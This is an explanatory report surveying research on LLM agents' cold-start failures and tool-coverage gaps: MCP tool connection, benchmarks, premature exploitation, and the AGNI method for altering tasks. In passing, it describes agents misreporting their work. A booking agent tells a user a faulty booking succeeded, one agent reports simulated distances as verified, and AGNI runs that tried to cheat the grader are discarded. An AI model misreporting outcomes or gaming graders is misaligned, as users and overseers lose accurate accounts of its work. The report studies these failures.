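# Cold-start failures and tool-coverage gaps in LLM agents in newly connected environments

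## Agents, tools and newly connected environments

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. The tools belong to other software, such as a calendar, a customer database or a command line. Agents often fail on their first tasks in software they have never used, and many of these problems are cold-start failures or tool-coverage gaps. A cold-start failure is a failure on an early task that the same agent would have avoided with prior experience of the software. A tool-coverage gap exists when tasks need tools that the agent does not have, does not find or has never used. Most research on these problems dates from 2025 and 2026 and relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring.

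### How an agent works

The language model in an agent only produces text. A second program, the harness, supplies the model with its context (the text it receives as input), passes on its tool calls and repeats this loop until the task ends. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, explains that the company's Claude models have no access of their own to the earlier turns of a conversation. At every turn, the harness has to resend the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions, along with anything new. An agent that learns how a piece of software behaves during one task also has to learn it again in the next, unless the harness has saved what it learned and puts it back into the context.

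A tool is a function, a command or an API endpoint (an address at which one program accepts requests from another). The model learns of a tool through its tool description, which consists of a name, an explanatory text and an argument schema (a machine-readable list of the inputs and their types). The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation gives the example of a tool named `weather_current`, which takes a required argument, `location`, and an optional one, `units`. The model writes out the tool's name with the arguments "San Francisco" and "imperial". The harness intercepts this text, sends the call to the program that runs the tool, and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either writes another call or finishes with an answer.

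Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a single call as

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s*′)

where *d* is the tool, *u* the arguments, *s* the state of the environment before the call, *f* the feedback and *s*′ the state afterwards. The environment is the software, data, permissions and tools in which the agent acts. What matters for early failures is that the agent receives *f* and never sees *s* or *s*′ directly. If the feedback is a bare confirmation, a call that did the wrong thing looks the same as a call that did the right one. The full record of steps and responses on one task is the trajectory, and it can end with a false report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the trajectory from the outcome: an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

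### What connecting an environment involves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting tools to agents. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and since December 2025 it has belonged to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports 5 billion downloads of MCP's software kits, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the growth is clear.

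MCP has three participants. The host is the application that contains the agent, such as a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over a network. For each server, the host creates a client, which maintains the connection. Someone gives the host the server's location and, where necessary, credentials. The client then sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool descriptions. The host merges the tools of all its servers into one registry for the model. To run a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments. Until July 2026, the client and server had to complete a handshake before these requests. That month's revision removed the handshake and sessions, according to the release announcement on the Model Context Protocol blog. Each request now includes the protocol version and client details, so any request can be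 the first.

A successful connection means only that the server has responded and listed some tools. The agent has not run any of them, and the list can contain little detail. In the draft of the next revision of the Model Context Protocol, the tools page requires a name and an input schema for each tool, but the text description and the output schema (the format of what the tool returns) are optional. The server may also vary the list with the caller's permissions, so an agent with a restricted account may receive a shorter list.

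When an agent is first connected to an environment, it knows what is in the model's weights, from training, and what is in its context. The weights may already hold a lot about familiar software, so a new connection to it need not cause much trouble. Anthropic recommends building on tools that Claude already understands, such as the command line. Details specific to the environment are more difficult. *PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) observes that descriptions and schemas specify how to call a tool but often leave out preconditions, state-dependent constraints and ways to recover from a failure. It studies the case in which the agent may read documentation and try tools before deployment but has seen no tasks from the environment. In this sense, a newly connected environment is one the agent can access but for which it has no demonstrations, past runs or user tasks to learn from.

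### An example with ten tools

Suppose that a company connects an agent to its office-booking system. The system is invented, but its defects are ordinary ones. It offers ten tools:

| Tool | Text of the tool description |
|---|---|
| `search_rooms` | List rooms with enough seats, with their slots on a date |
| `get_room` | Show the equipment and location of a room |
| `create_booking` | Book a room (room, date, start, duration, attendees) |
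| `get_booking` | Show one booking |
| `list_bookings` | List the bookings on a date |
| `change_booking` | Change the time or room of a booking |
| `cancel_booking` | Cancel a booking |
| `find_employee` | Find an employee's number by name |
| `order_catering` | Order food and drink for a booking |
| `report_fault` | Report a fault in a room |

A user asks the agent to book a room for eight people on 14 April from 14:00 to 15:00 and to invite Maria Lopez. The task needs three of the ten tools: `search_rooms` to find a room, `find_employee` to get Lopez's number, and `create_booking` to reserve the room. The agent can fail in at least three ways on its first attempt.

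The agent may act on a wrong assumption. The schema for `create_booking` gives `duration` as a whole number, without a unit. The agent enters 60, meaning minutes, but the system counts in quarter-hours and reserves the room for fifteen hours instead of one. The system accepts the booking, and the agent tells the user that it succeeded. Real software has similar conflicts. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that day 0 of the week is Monday in one standard Python function and Sunday in its JavaScript counterpart. In the to-do application Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others. A model that has learned both conventions in training still cannot tell from an integer alone which one applies.

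An unknown return format can cause a similar failure even when all the arguments are correct. `search_rooms` has no output schema, and for each room it returns a list headed `slots`. The agent assumes these are free times, but they are the occupied ones. It books a room that lists 14:00 to 15:00, and the system puts the request on a waiting list behind another meeting and again returns a plain acceptance. A call to `get_booking` would have shown the status, but nothing in the feedback indicated that one was needed.

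The last possibility is an absent tool. If the agent's account has no permission to read the staff directory, the server lists nine tools, without `find_employee`, and gives no sign that a tenth exists. Because `create_booking` accepts attendees only by number, the agent might invent a number, leave Lopez out, or tell the user that it cannot send the invitation. If `get_booking` happens to show attendees with their numbers, an agent that has used the system before could take Lopez's number from an old meeting. Failure by an agent new to the system would then be both a tool-coverage gap and a cold-start failure. If there is no other way to get the number, experience cannot help, because the fault lies in the set of tools. The best the agent can do is report the problem accurately to the user.

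### Cold-start failure as a comparison

Researchers cannot identify a cold-start failure from a single failed run, because the definition depends on what the same agent would have done with experience. They estimate the effect by running the agent on the same tasks with and without experience in its context, keeping the model, harness, tools and starting state fixed. If the agent solves a share *p*₀ of the tasks without experience and *p*₁ with it, the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ measures the net benefit of experience. This difference is a lower bound on the share of tasks that are cold-start failures, since experience may also make the agent fail tasks it would otherwise have solved.

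In November 2026, Xu, Yin and colleagues published a comparison of agents with and without experience of a service. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, and gave six models (Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and the Flash versions of Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4) a task in one of them, either directly or after a similar task on the same version of the service. When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, the agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience and in 100% with it. The failures came from the agents' default assumptions. Every agent without experience succeeded when the service numbered January as month 1, but only 40% did when it numbered January as month 0. The services accepted the wrong calls without returning an error. When the agents could search complete documentation, their success rate without experience was between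 88% and 100%, so most of the cold-start problem in these small services came from missing information that the documentation could have included.

The 37-point difference is probably larger than an agent would achieve unaided, because of how the experiment was designed. When the documentation was incomplete, the user's request in the earlier task stated what the values meant, and the researchers repeated that task until the agent got it right, so the agent's experience was always correct. Experience also has to be current. Agents whose experience came from before an unannounced change to the service did worse than agents with none.

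The larger experiments use benchmarks, and five of these recur in the literature. Choi and colleagues describe and use the first three, and Anthropic describes the other two.

- AppWorld is a set of simulated everyday applications for which the agent writes code, with scoring by the final state of the applications.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests structured function calls, and its third version includes tasks in which a parameter or a function is missing.
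- MCP-Universe tests agents on real MCP servers, for work such as managing code repositories, financial analysis and 3D design.
- Tau-bench, with its successor tau2-bench, simulates customer service in areas such as retail and air travel, and a second model plays the customer.
- Terminal-Bench consists of technical tasks on the command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source.

### Ability and chance

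Some failures would occur however much experience the agent had, because the model cannot plan or reason well enough for the task. *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, October 2026) helps distinguish these from failures caused by inexperience. It compares agents with and without procedural memory, which is written guidance on how to do things in an environment. The harness places this guidance in the context, and the model's weights stay fixed. The guidance came from practice on tasks that the system made up for itself. On AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 44.3% of the tasks without memory and 60.2% with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 80.6% without memory, and the same guidance added 8.3 percentage points.

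On balance, the memory removed a little under a third of GPT-5.4-mini's failures. The stronger model without any guidance still did 20 points better than the weaker model with it, and most of that difference seems to come from general ability. However, the memory surely did not contain everything that experience could teach, so some of the remaining failures may be cold-start failures too. AppWorld has also been public since 2024, so some of what looks like general ability may be experience gained from material about AppWorld in the training data.

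The other confounder is chance, because model outputs vary between runs and an agent can fail a task once and pass it the next time without having learned anything. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over runs. A stricter score is pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which passes three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Edy and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini without memory averaged 44.3% on AppWorld over five runs but solved only 14.9% of the tasks in all five.

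A gain from experience therefore has to be large relative to the spread between runs. The 15.9-point gain on AppWorld is far larger than its standard error of 1.4. On AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 31.7% to 36.0%, with standard errors of 3.2 and 1.5 points, a difference that chance could explain. These standard errors also cover only repeated use of one finished memory, and a second round of practice might have produced a better or worse memory.

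Choi and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether an agent's performance improves as it accumulates experience. Their agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, began with an empty memory and updated it after each AppWorld task. They shuffled the tasks into 18 different orders so that an unlucky run of hard tasks at the start could not produce the result. The agent solved 74.4% of its first ten tasks and 80.4% of the full test set, while the same model without memory solved 69.6%. The early deficit is modest, at about six points, and it affects the agent's first users.

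### Other meanings of "cold start"

The term "cold start" is older than LLM agents and has several unrelated uses. In recommender systems, the cold-start problem is that a new user or product has no ratings from which to predict preferences. In cloud computing, a cold start is the delay while a server loads a program that has been idle. This delay can slow an agent's first tool call or make it time out, regardless of what the agent knows.

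Two further uses of "cold start" come from research on agents itself and are easier to confuse with the one in this report. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, a "cold start" is often a preliminary phase of supervised training on examples. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) uses the term this way. The model first learns to predict states of the environment from its own recorded interactions, then undergoes reinforcement learning. Here "cold start" refers to part of the remedy, which changes the model's weights. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) applies the term to a controller that decides when an agent should consult or tidy its memory. In a sequence of 134 simulated household tasks, an agent whose controller started from zero values solved 33.3% of the first 30 tasks, against 46.7% with preset values. On the remaining tasks, the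 rates were nearly equal, at 73.1% and 74.0%. This pattern resembles that of an agent new to its environment, but the controller initially lacked a policy for using memory.

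## Acting before gathering information

The booking agent that entered 60 for a one-hour meeting could have first called `get_booking` on an existing meeting and compared its times with its `duration`. Instead, it assumed that `duration` was in minutes, an interpretation its training had made likely. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, call this premature exploitation, which means acting on prior knowledge (exploitation) before gathering enough information about the environment (exploration).

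Acting without checking first is often harmless. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, asked agents to create two files in a directory without telling them that the directory did not exist. IBM's Granite 4 Small created the directory without checking and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. In general, checking first is worthwhile when the expected harm from a wrong assumption outweighs the time and compute of an extra call. An agent in a newly connected environment has little basis for estimating how likely its assumptions are to be wrong.

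### Assumed contents and unexamined tools

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian et al., 2026) identifies two main forms of premature exploitation in failed runs of GPT-5-mini. In the first, the agent makes assumptions about data it hasn't inspected. It finds the right note or record but writes code for an assumed format without opening it, or it uses a field called `card_id` when the real name is `payment_card_id`. In the second, the agent uses only the tools it already knows. When asked to delete a payment card from all of a user's applications, it deletes the card in one and never checks whether the others store cards too.

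A wrong field name usually produces an error, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself. But if the agent overlooks a tool, every call it makes can succeed without any sign in the feedback that part of the task is unfinished.

A wrong guess about a database's contents can also go unnoticed. In a study published in December 2025, Roig read 900 trajectories by hand, 30 from each of three models on each of ten tasks. In the database tasks, agents had a tool that returned the schema (the table and column names). Granite 4 Small usually skipped it and queried `orders`, when the table was actually named `enterprise_orders`. The resulting error often led it to look up the real names. But when it guessed a filter value, such as "SW" for a region, the query ran normally and matched nothing, so the agent reported zero as the answer.

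### The closest match from training

Microsoft's *When the model has never seen your code* (2026) describes how coding agents handle a company's internal software that was absent from the model's training data. The model seldom reports that it does not know the software. Instead, it writes code as if the software were the most similar product in its training data, an error the article calls the "closest-match trap".

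The article's example is an internal library with a method called `SessionManager.initialize()`, which takes a configuration object with required fields. The model's training data includes similar methods from Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud libraries, and the model imitates whichever one best matches the surrounding names and imports. The code has the right function names, because they appear in the user's request or in nearby files, but the arguments may be in the wrong order and the start-up sequence may come from another product. One wrong match can affect many calls, because the agent also copies error handling and naming conventions from the same library.

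Microsoft recommends a baseline run, in which the agent gets the code and a task but no explanation of the library, to find out which product the model is treating the library as. For example, if an internal login library identifies services by certificates but the agent passes it a `clientId` and a `scope`, the agent is treating it as OAuth, a common standard based on access tokens. The account comes from a practitioner and contains no failure counts, so it explains a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. Roig's trajectories show the same behaviour in practice, with the agent guessing the table name `orders`, which many databases would use. Internal software tends to build on public standards such as SQL, so much of the closest match is usually correct, and the agent mainly needs to learn where the software departs from those standards.

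Ye and colleagues (May 2026) trace premature exploitation to training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for completing tasks in environments that stay much the same, which does little to encourage exploration of new ones. They let agents explore without a task and measured how much the agents discovered (exploration checkpoint coverage). Agents trained only on task rewards often stopped early or revisited familiar states. Roig's results complicate this explanation. DeepSeek V3.1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek V3 but more training for agent work, scored 92.2% on the full benchmark, while V3 scored 59.4%. V3.1 also checked its assumptions far more than the other two models whose trajectories Roig read. Training on tasks may therefore teach an agent to investigate before acting, if it loses the reward by guessing. However, Roig cautions that developers disclose too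 little about their training for anyone to link a behaviour to a particular method.

The tendency also varies with the situation. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times in a row which of two other agents should do a job. They generally settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs they stayed with the worse one to the end. By contrast, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models did most of their scanning and measuring in the earliest steps, then moved towards the goal. One likely reason is that the environment offered actions named "scan" and "measure", which hint that the agent should gather information, while a familiar-looking API gives no such hint.

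Even a single model can be inconsistent about checking data before acting. On one database task, DeepSeek V3.1 checked which region codes existed in 27 of 30 trials, and it solved all 30. On a task with four data files, it failed 10 of 30 trials, each time because it had previewed only a few lines and guessed the remaining values.

### Three counts of failed runs

Three research groups have counted how often agents fail for lack of information. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, examined 142 failed runs, with 3,656 turns between agent and environment. The tasks covered airline and retail customer service, a file system, customer records and medical records, and the models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The researchers divided each task into subtasks and labelled a run by the first subtask that failed, so that an early mistake would not count again through its consequences. Their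 taxonomy has three categories:

- **Exploration failures.** The agent does not gather the information the task requires. Either it does not reach the data, or it loses track of where it is, for example by mistaking its current directory.
- **Exploitation failures.** The agent has the information and misuses it. It processes a tool's output wrongly, breaks a rule of the domain or departs from the user's instructions.
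- **Resource exhaustion.** The agent reaches the limit of 20 turns or 20,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

Exploration failures made up 30% of the failures for GPT-4.1, 27% for GPT-4.1 mini and 29% for o3. Of GPT-4.1's 53 failures, 16 were exploration failures, and 10 of those came from the medical records environment. The tool there returns only part of a patient's history by default, and the agents often treated it as complete. Without the medical tasks, exploration failures would have made up 6 of GPT-4.1's remaining 42 failures, or 14%.

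Jiang and colleagues (June 2026) examined 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini on AppWorld and 30 on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For each run, they checked whether the agent had the necessary information in its context when it made a state-changing call. The information was missing in 11 of the AppWorld failures and 8 of the ALFWorld failures. In another 10 AppWorld failures and 20 ALFWorld failures, the agent had the information but acted against it.

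The labelling is rough. On AppWorld, another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each run and chose a main cause. On ALFWorld, a script counted information as missing if the agent had not seen enough of the objects it needed. That rule also applies to an agent that searched diligently but ran out of steps.

The highest count comes from *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, February 2026), a benchmark whose environments have hidden rules. In one, the agent must turn on a set of lights, but each switch works only when certain other lights are on or off. In another, it must install software packages whose dependencies it cannot see. The researchers read 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found limited exploration in 38, meaning that the agent had settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives systematically. They found poor planning in only two.

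| Study | Failed runs | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 142, three models | First failed subtask was one of gathering information | 27–30% |
| Jiang and colleagues, AppWorld | 30, GPT-5-mini | Main cause was information the agent had not obtained | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Jiang and colleagues, ALFWorld | 30, GPT-5-mini | Agent had not seen enough of the required objects | 8 of 30 (27%) |
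| Xu, Yan and colleagues | 47, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Limited exploration was among the causes | 38 of 47 (81%) |

These results do not show that Gemini 3 Pro Preview explores less than the older models. Xu, Yan and colleagues allowed several labels per run and assigned 80 labels to 47 runs, whereas the other two groups reported one category per run. The benchmark also hides its rules on purpose, so weak exploration is more likely to cause failure than it would be in a customer-service task with written policies. The AppWorld figure is based on only 30 runs, and its 95% confidence interval extends from about 22% to 54%.

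These figures are also all shares of failures, so they depend on how often the agent fails for other reasons. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, 10 of them for lack of information. If a newer model fails the same 10 for lack of information but only 10 others, the share doubles from 25% to 50%, although the agent explores no less than before. All the models in the table have since had successors, so the shares for current models are unknown.

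Counts of failures also miss runs in which an agent guessed correctly. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents complete tasks in text-based games and then answer questions about their surroundings. GPT-5.1 solved 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B solved 34% and answered 59%. Task success is evidently a poor guide to what an agent has learned about its environment. The question scores don't directly measure exploration either, because "cannot be known" was the correct answer whenever the agent had not encountered the evidence. GPT-5.1's lowest score was 36%, on questions about properties that an agent can discover only by trying an action, such as whether a box is locked.

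### Changing the environment

If agents do not look for information, the environment can supply it unasked. Song and colleagues left the models and prompts alone and changed what the existing tools returned:

- The medical-records tool reported how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved.
- The command for changing directory returned the new location and its contents.
- Tools performed common calculations and rule checks themselves, for instance by listing products in order of price or marking which reservations the agent could change.
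- Some tools anticipated the next call. A request for a customer's profile also returned the customer's orders.

Success rates rose by an average of 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the type of task. The researchers had designed the changes after studying failures on some of the tasks, and the average gain on those tasks was 11.8 points. The average gain on tasks they had held back was 7.0 points, which is the better estimate of the likely gain in a new deployment.

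On the medical tasks, GPT-4.1's failures to reach the data fell from ten to zero, but its total failures fell only from 11 to 5 because four runs now exceeded the token limit and one broke a rule. Reading complete patient histories also raised the cost of these tasks by 29% to 33%, although the changes lowered costs overall.

Error messages can serve the same purpose. Microsoft contrasts the message "Invalid configuration" with one that lists the required fields and notes that the fields received look like OAuth. From the second, the agent can learn both what to send and which wrong assumption it made. This only works if the environment rejects the call. The booking system accepted a `duration` of 60, so it returned no error. All these remedies also require control over the tools, or over a layer between them and the agent, which a customer of someone else's software may not have.

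### Which failures experience would prevent

Premature exploitation explains a failure only if the agent would have succeeded with the missing information. Roig offers a fairly direct test. Granite 4 Small solved 13 of 30 trials of a database task on which it tended to guess the schema. When the instructions told it to begin with the schema tool, it solved 30 of 30, so it was already able to write the query. A harness that had saved the schema from an earlier session would probably have helped about as much, so most of the 17 failures look like cold-start failures. But the added instruction contained no facts about the database, so a general habit of looking first was enough to prevent them.

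DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 52.9% to 87.5% on a harder database task with a similar instruction. That gain is harder to interpret because the instruction also told the agent to answer zero if a company was missing from the database. Without that instruction, the agent sometimes substituted a company with a similar name.

Experience is most useful for facts that stay the same between tasks. For example, Roig's harness accepted only one tool call per turn, but its instructions accidentally omitted this limit. Llama 4 Maverick typically sent several calls at once, received an error and adapted within a few turns. It repeated the mistake in nearly every trial because each one began with an empty context. One sentence saved from an earlier trial would have prevented this. Similarly, with the partial medical histories, an agent that had once discovered the tool's default could have requested the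 remaining records every time.

Other facts change with each task, so an agent cannot learn them from past experience. Every AppWorld task has its own simulated user, so the agent can reuse a field name from an earlier task but not the contents of a shopping cart. Jiang and colleagues put both kinds of fact in one category, so only some of their 11 AppWorld cases can be cold-start failures. In the rest, the agent has to read the current state before it acts.

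In one proposed remedy, a second agent inspects each state-changing call before it runs, reads any missing information and rejects the call if the evidence contradicts it. This raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 63.7% to 78.0% on AppWorld's standard test and from 42.0% to 62.6% on its harder test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.2 and 10.8 points, respectively. Some of the improvement came from reminding the agent of facts it had already received, so the gains overstate the effect of missing information.

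It seems to matter when the agent inspects its environment. On the harder test, a short prompt to inspect actual contents instead of guessing raised GPT-5-mini's rate to 54.2% without the second agent. On the standard test, a prompt to survey the environment before making any changes did not help. The rate was 61.9% against 63.7%, a difference that chance could explain. At the start of a task, the agent does not know which details its later calls will depend on.

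Xu, Yan and colleagues tested how much information helps by giving the models the hidden rules. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's success rate rose from 44% to 100% on the lights task and from 66% to 97% on the software package task, so lack of knowledge was the obstacle in both. On a third task, managing an electricity grid, its success rate was 30% without the rules and 17% with them. The drop may be due to chance, since there were only 30 grid tasks, but the rules clearly did not make the problem easy.

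An agent that has to learn a rule from experience, rather than being told it, can also learn the wrong rule. In one pattern the researchers describe, a light works only if a second light is on and a third is off. An agent that switches on the first light just after the second may conclude that the first needs only the second. The agent did explore, but its evidence did not support that conclusion, so the error is one of reasoning. Experience of one case also did not transfer to others. A worked example of a software-package task barely changed Gemini's success rate (67% against 66%), presumably because each task has different dependencies.

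Agents sometimes fail even when they have all the information they need. After reading the schema, Granite 4 Small and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes filtered orders by ID when the question was about their value. On another task, DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 of 30 trials because it multiplied order values by a price from an irrelevant table. Song and colleagues found that models that had miscalculated an average during a task consistently calculated it correctly when given only the relevant numbers. They attribute such errors to distraction by the rest of the context. Adding more experience to the context may not help with these errors and might make them worse.

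In Song and colleagues' data, the clearest candidates for cold-start failures are the ten incomplete medical histories, which account for 19% of GPT-4.1's 53 failures. The three cases in which the model lost track of its directory are not candidates, because the current directory changes during every task. Even 19% is probably too high, because only six more medical tasks succeeded when the environment supplied the missing information, about 11% of the original failures, and a model with experience of the environment would have run into the same token limit.

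## Keeping a plan that the environment has made wrong

Even an agent that checks its environment may carry on with a plan that the environment contradicts. Suppose the booking agent enters a `duration` of 60 for a one-hour meeting, then calls `get_booking` and reads that the meeting ends at 05:00 the next morning. To put this right, the agent has to get through four steps:

1. It meets the surprise, meaning that the evidence appears in its context.
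2. It recognises that 05:00 conflicts with what it expected.
3. It diagnoses the cause, which is that the system counts in quarter-hours.
4. It revises the plan and shortens the booking to four quarter-hours.

Premature exploitation often keeps an agent from reaching the first step, because the agent never looks for the evidence. The other steps depend on how the agent uses evidence it already has.

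### Failures at each step

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, altered the environments of command-line tasks without telling the agents. Three of their examples show failures at different steps:

- GPT-5.5 had to build a web service. It compiled the program but never started it, so it never met the start-up error that an altered database setting caused.
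- GPT-OSS-120B had to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages. It saw that installation still failed but blamed the Python version, without checking the configuration file that was blocking the search for packages.
- Kimi-2.6 had to restore a lost edit to a biography. It saw that Git, the version-control system, had reused an old decision and kept the old text. It then accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved and left the old text in place.

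In all three cases, another run of the same model on the same task succeeded, so the models could take the missing step but did not take it reliably.

Failures of recognition leave less trace because the agent says nothing about the evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers a search for these failures in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 runs, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. No agent mentioned this evidence in 41 of the 68, and in another 19 an agent mentioned it but did not change course. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

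Wang and colleagues found 34 runs in which the agents responded to trouble, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the mistaken belief. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents repeated the same loop in a different form.

These counts describe how failures unfold, not how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample contains no runs in which an agent noticed its error and recovered. The labels also came from a language model, Claude. For 88 of the runs, the researchers compared the step where Claude said the error began with the decisive step marked by human annotators, and the two were at most one step apart in 59% of cases. They report no similar comparison for the labels on ignored evidence.

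Evidence that a plan is wrong can also arrive too late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed command-line runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with human annotators settling every label. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and was past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble came only around step 16. The annotators counted a run as past recovery if they saw no successful correction afterwards, so a better agent might still have managed one. Even so, many of these agents would have needed to test their work earlier, not just react better to the eventual error.

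### How AGNI breaks an assumption

To study recognition, diagnosis and revision, researchers need tasks in which the environment is sure to contradict the agent's usual plan. In September 2026, Singh and colleagues introduced AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a pipeline that makes such tasks out of existing ones. One of its tasks asks the agent to count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a set of log files. The pipeline works as follows:

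1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions that they relied on but that the instructions do not guarantee. An agent that runs a standard text search on the logs assumes that they use the common UTF-8 encoding.
3. GPT-5.5 proposes a change that makes one assumption false, and implements it. Here it converts the logs to UTF-16, which puts extra zero bytes between the letters, so the usual search finds nothing. The instructions and the grader stay the same.
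4. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution passes, and GPT-5.5 solves the task in at least one of eight fresh attempts.
5. GPT-5.5 reads the new trajectories. AGNI drops the task if any run succeeded without adapting to the change, or if any run tried to cheat the grader.

The assumptions concern what the agent observes, which commands it can use, what the environment permits and how the environment responds to actions.

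Each task then exists in three versions: the original, the altered one, and the altered one with a statement of what is different but no advice on how to cope. If *P*<sub>base</sub>, *P*<sub>novel</sub> and *P*<sub>disc</sub> are an agent's pass@1 rates on the three, the measures are

adaptation gap = *P*<sub>base</sub> − *P*<sub>novel</sub>

disclosure gain = *P*<sub>disc</sub> − *P*<sub>novel</sub>

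recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

For example, an agent might solve 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the altered tasks and 81% of the altered tasks with disclosure. Its adaptation gap would be 30 points, its disclosure gain 21 points and its recovery fraction 21 ÷ 30, or 70%.

The disclosure gain is similar to the measure of cold-start failure, *p*₁ − *p*₀, which compares the same agent with and without experience. Disclosure gives the agent one fact that it could have learned from earlier use of the environment. However, disclosure is more favorable to the agent than experience, because the fact is always correct and the agent receives it just when it matters.

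### Results for seven models

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on altered tasks from three sources: Endless Terminals (140 pairs of original and altered tasks), TB-Lite (118) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87). Each model attempted each task five times. The table gives the percentage solved before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
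| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| **Average** | **84.1 → 53.4** | **63.6 → 37.6** | **56.2 → 39.8** |

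Every model did worse on the altered tasks in every set. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much a model's score would drop. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but more than 12 points lower than both on the altered ones.

The adaptation gap is misleading when models start from different levels, because an agent cannot lose tasks it was already failing. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 had similar gaps (14.3 and 12.4 points), but Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds of its successes and Kimi-2.6 lost only a sixth.

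On the Endless Terminals tasks, telling the agent what was different recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap (59.2% to 82.1% across the models), or roughly 22 of the 31 points lost. The failures this fixed would count as cold-start failures if the agent would have learned the same fact from earlier use of the environment. In the remaining failures, knowing what was different did not help the agent enough to complete the task.

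The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label the steps that each run reached. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 then diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully revised its approach in 77.5%. Grok-4.20 diagnosed the cause in 55.3% and successfully revised its approach in 47.1%, so its larger drop came between recognition and diagnosis. It also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

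The comparison is not quite fair to Grok-4.20, which ran in its non-reasoning mode while GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort. Extra reasoning can make a large difference, as with GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 41.5% of the altered Endless Terminals tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and had the smallest gap on these tasks, and Kimi-2.6 did better at medium effort than at high.

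### GPT-5.5 as builder and judge

AGNI drew its assumptions from attempts by GPT-5.5, which also generated the changes, selected which tasks to keep and labelled the runs. This could distort the results in several ways.

Changes aimed at GPT-5.5's habits might miss models that work differently and so understate those models' gaps. Singh and colleagues checked for this by searching for commands that touched the changed component. Every model ran such commands in at least 90.7% of its attempts at the altered tasks, and no more than 2.7% of any model's successes avoided the component. The changes therefore seem to affect most ways of doing these tasks.

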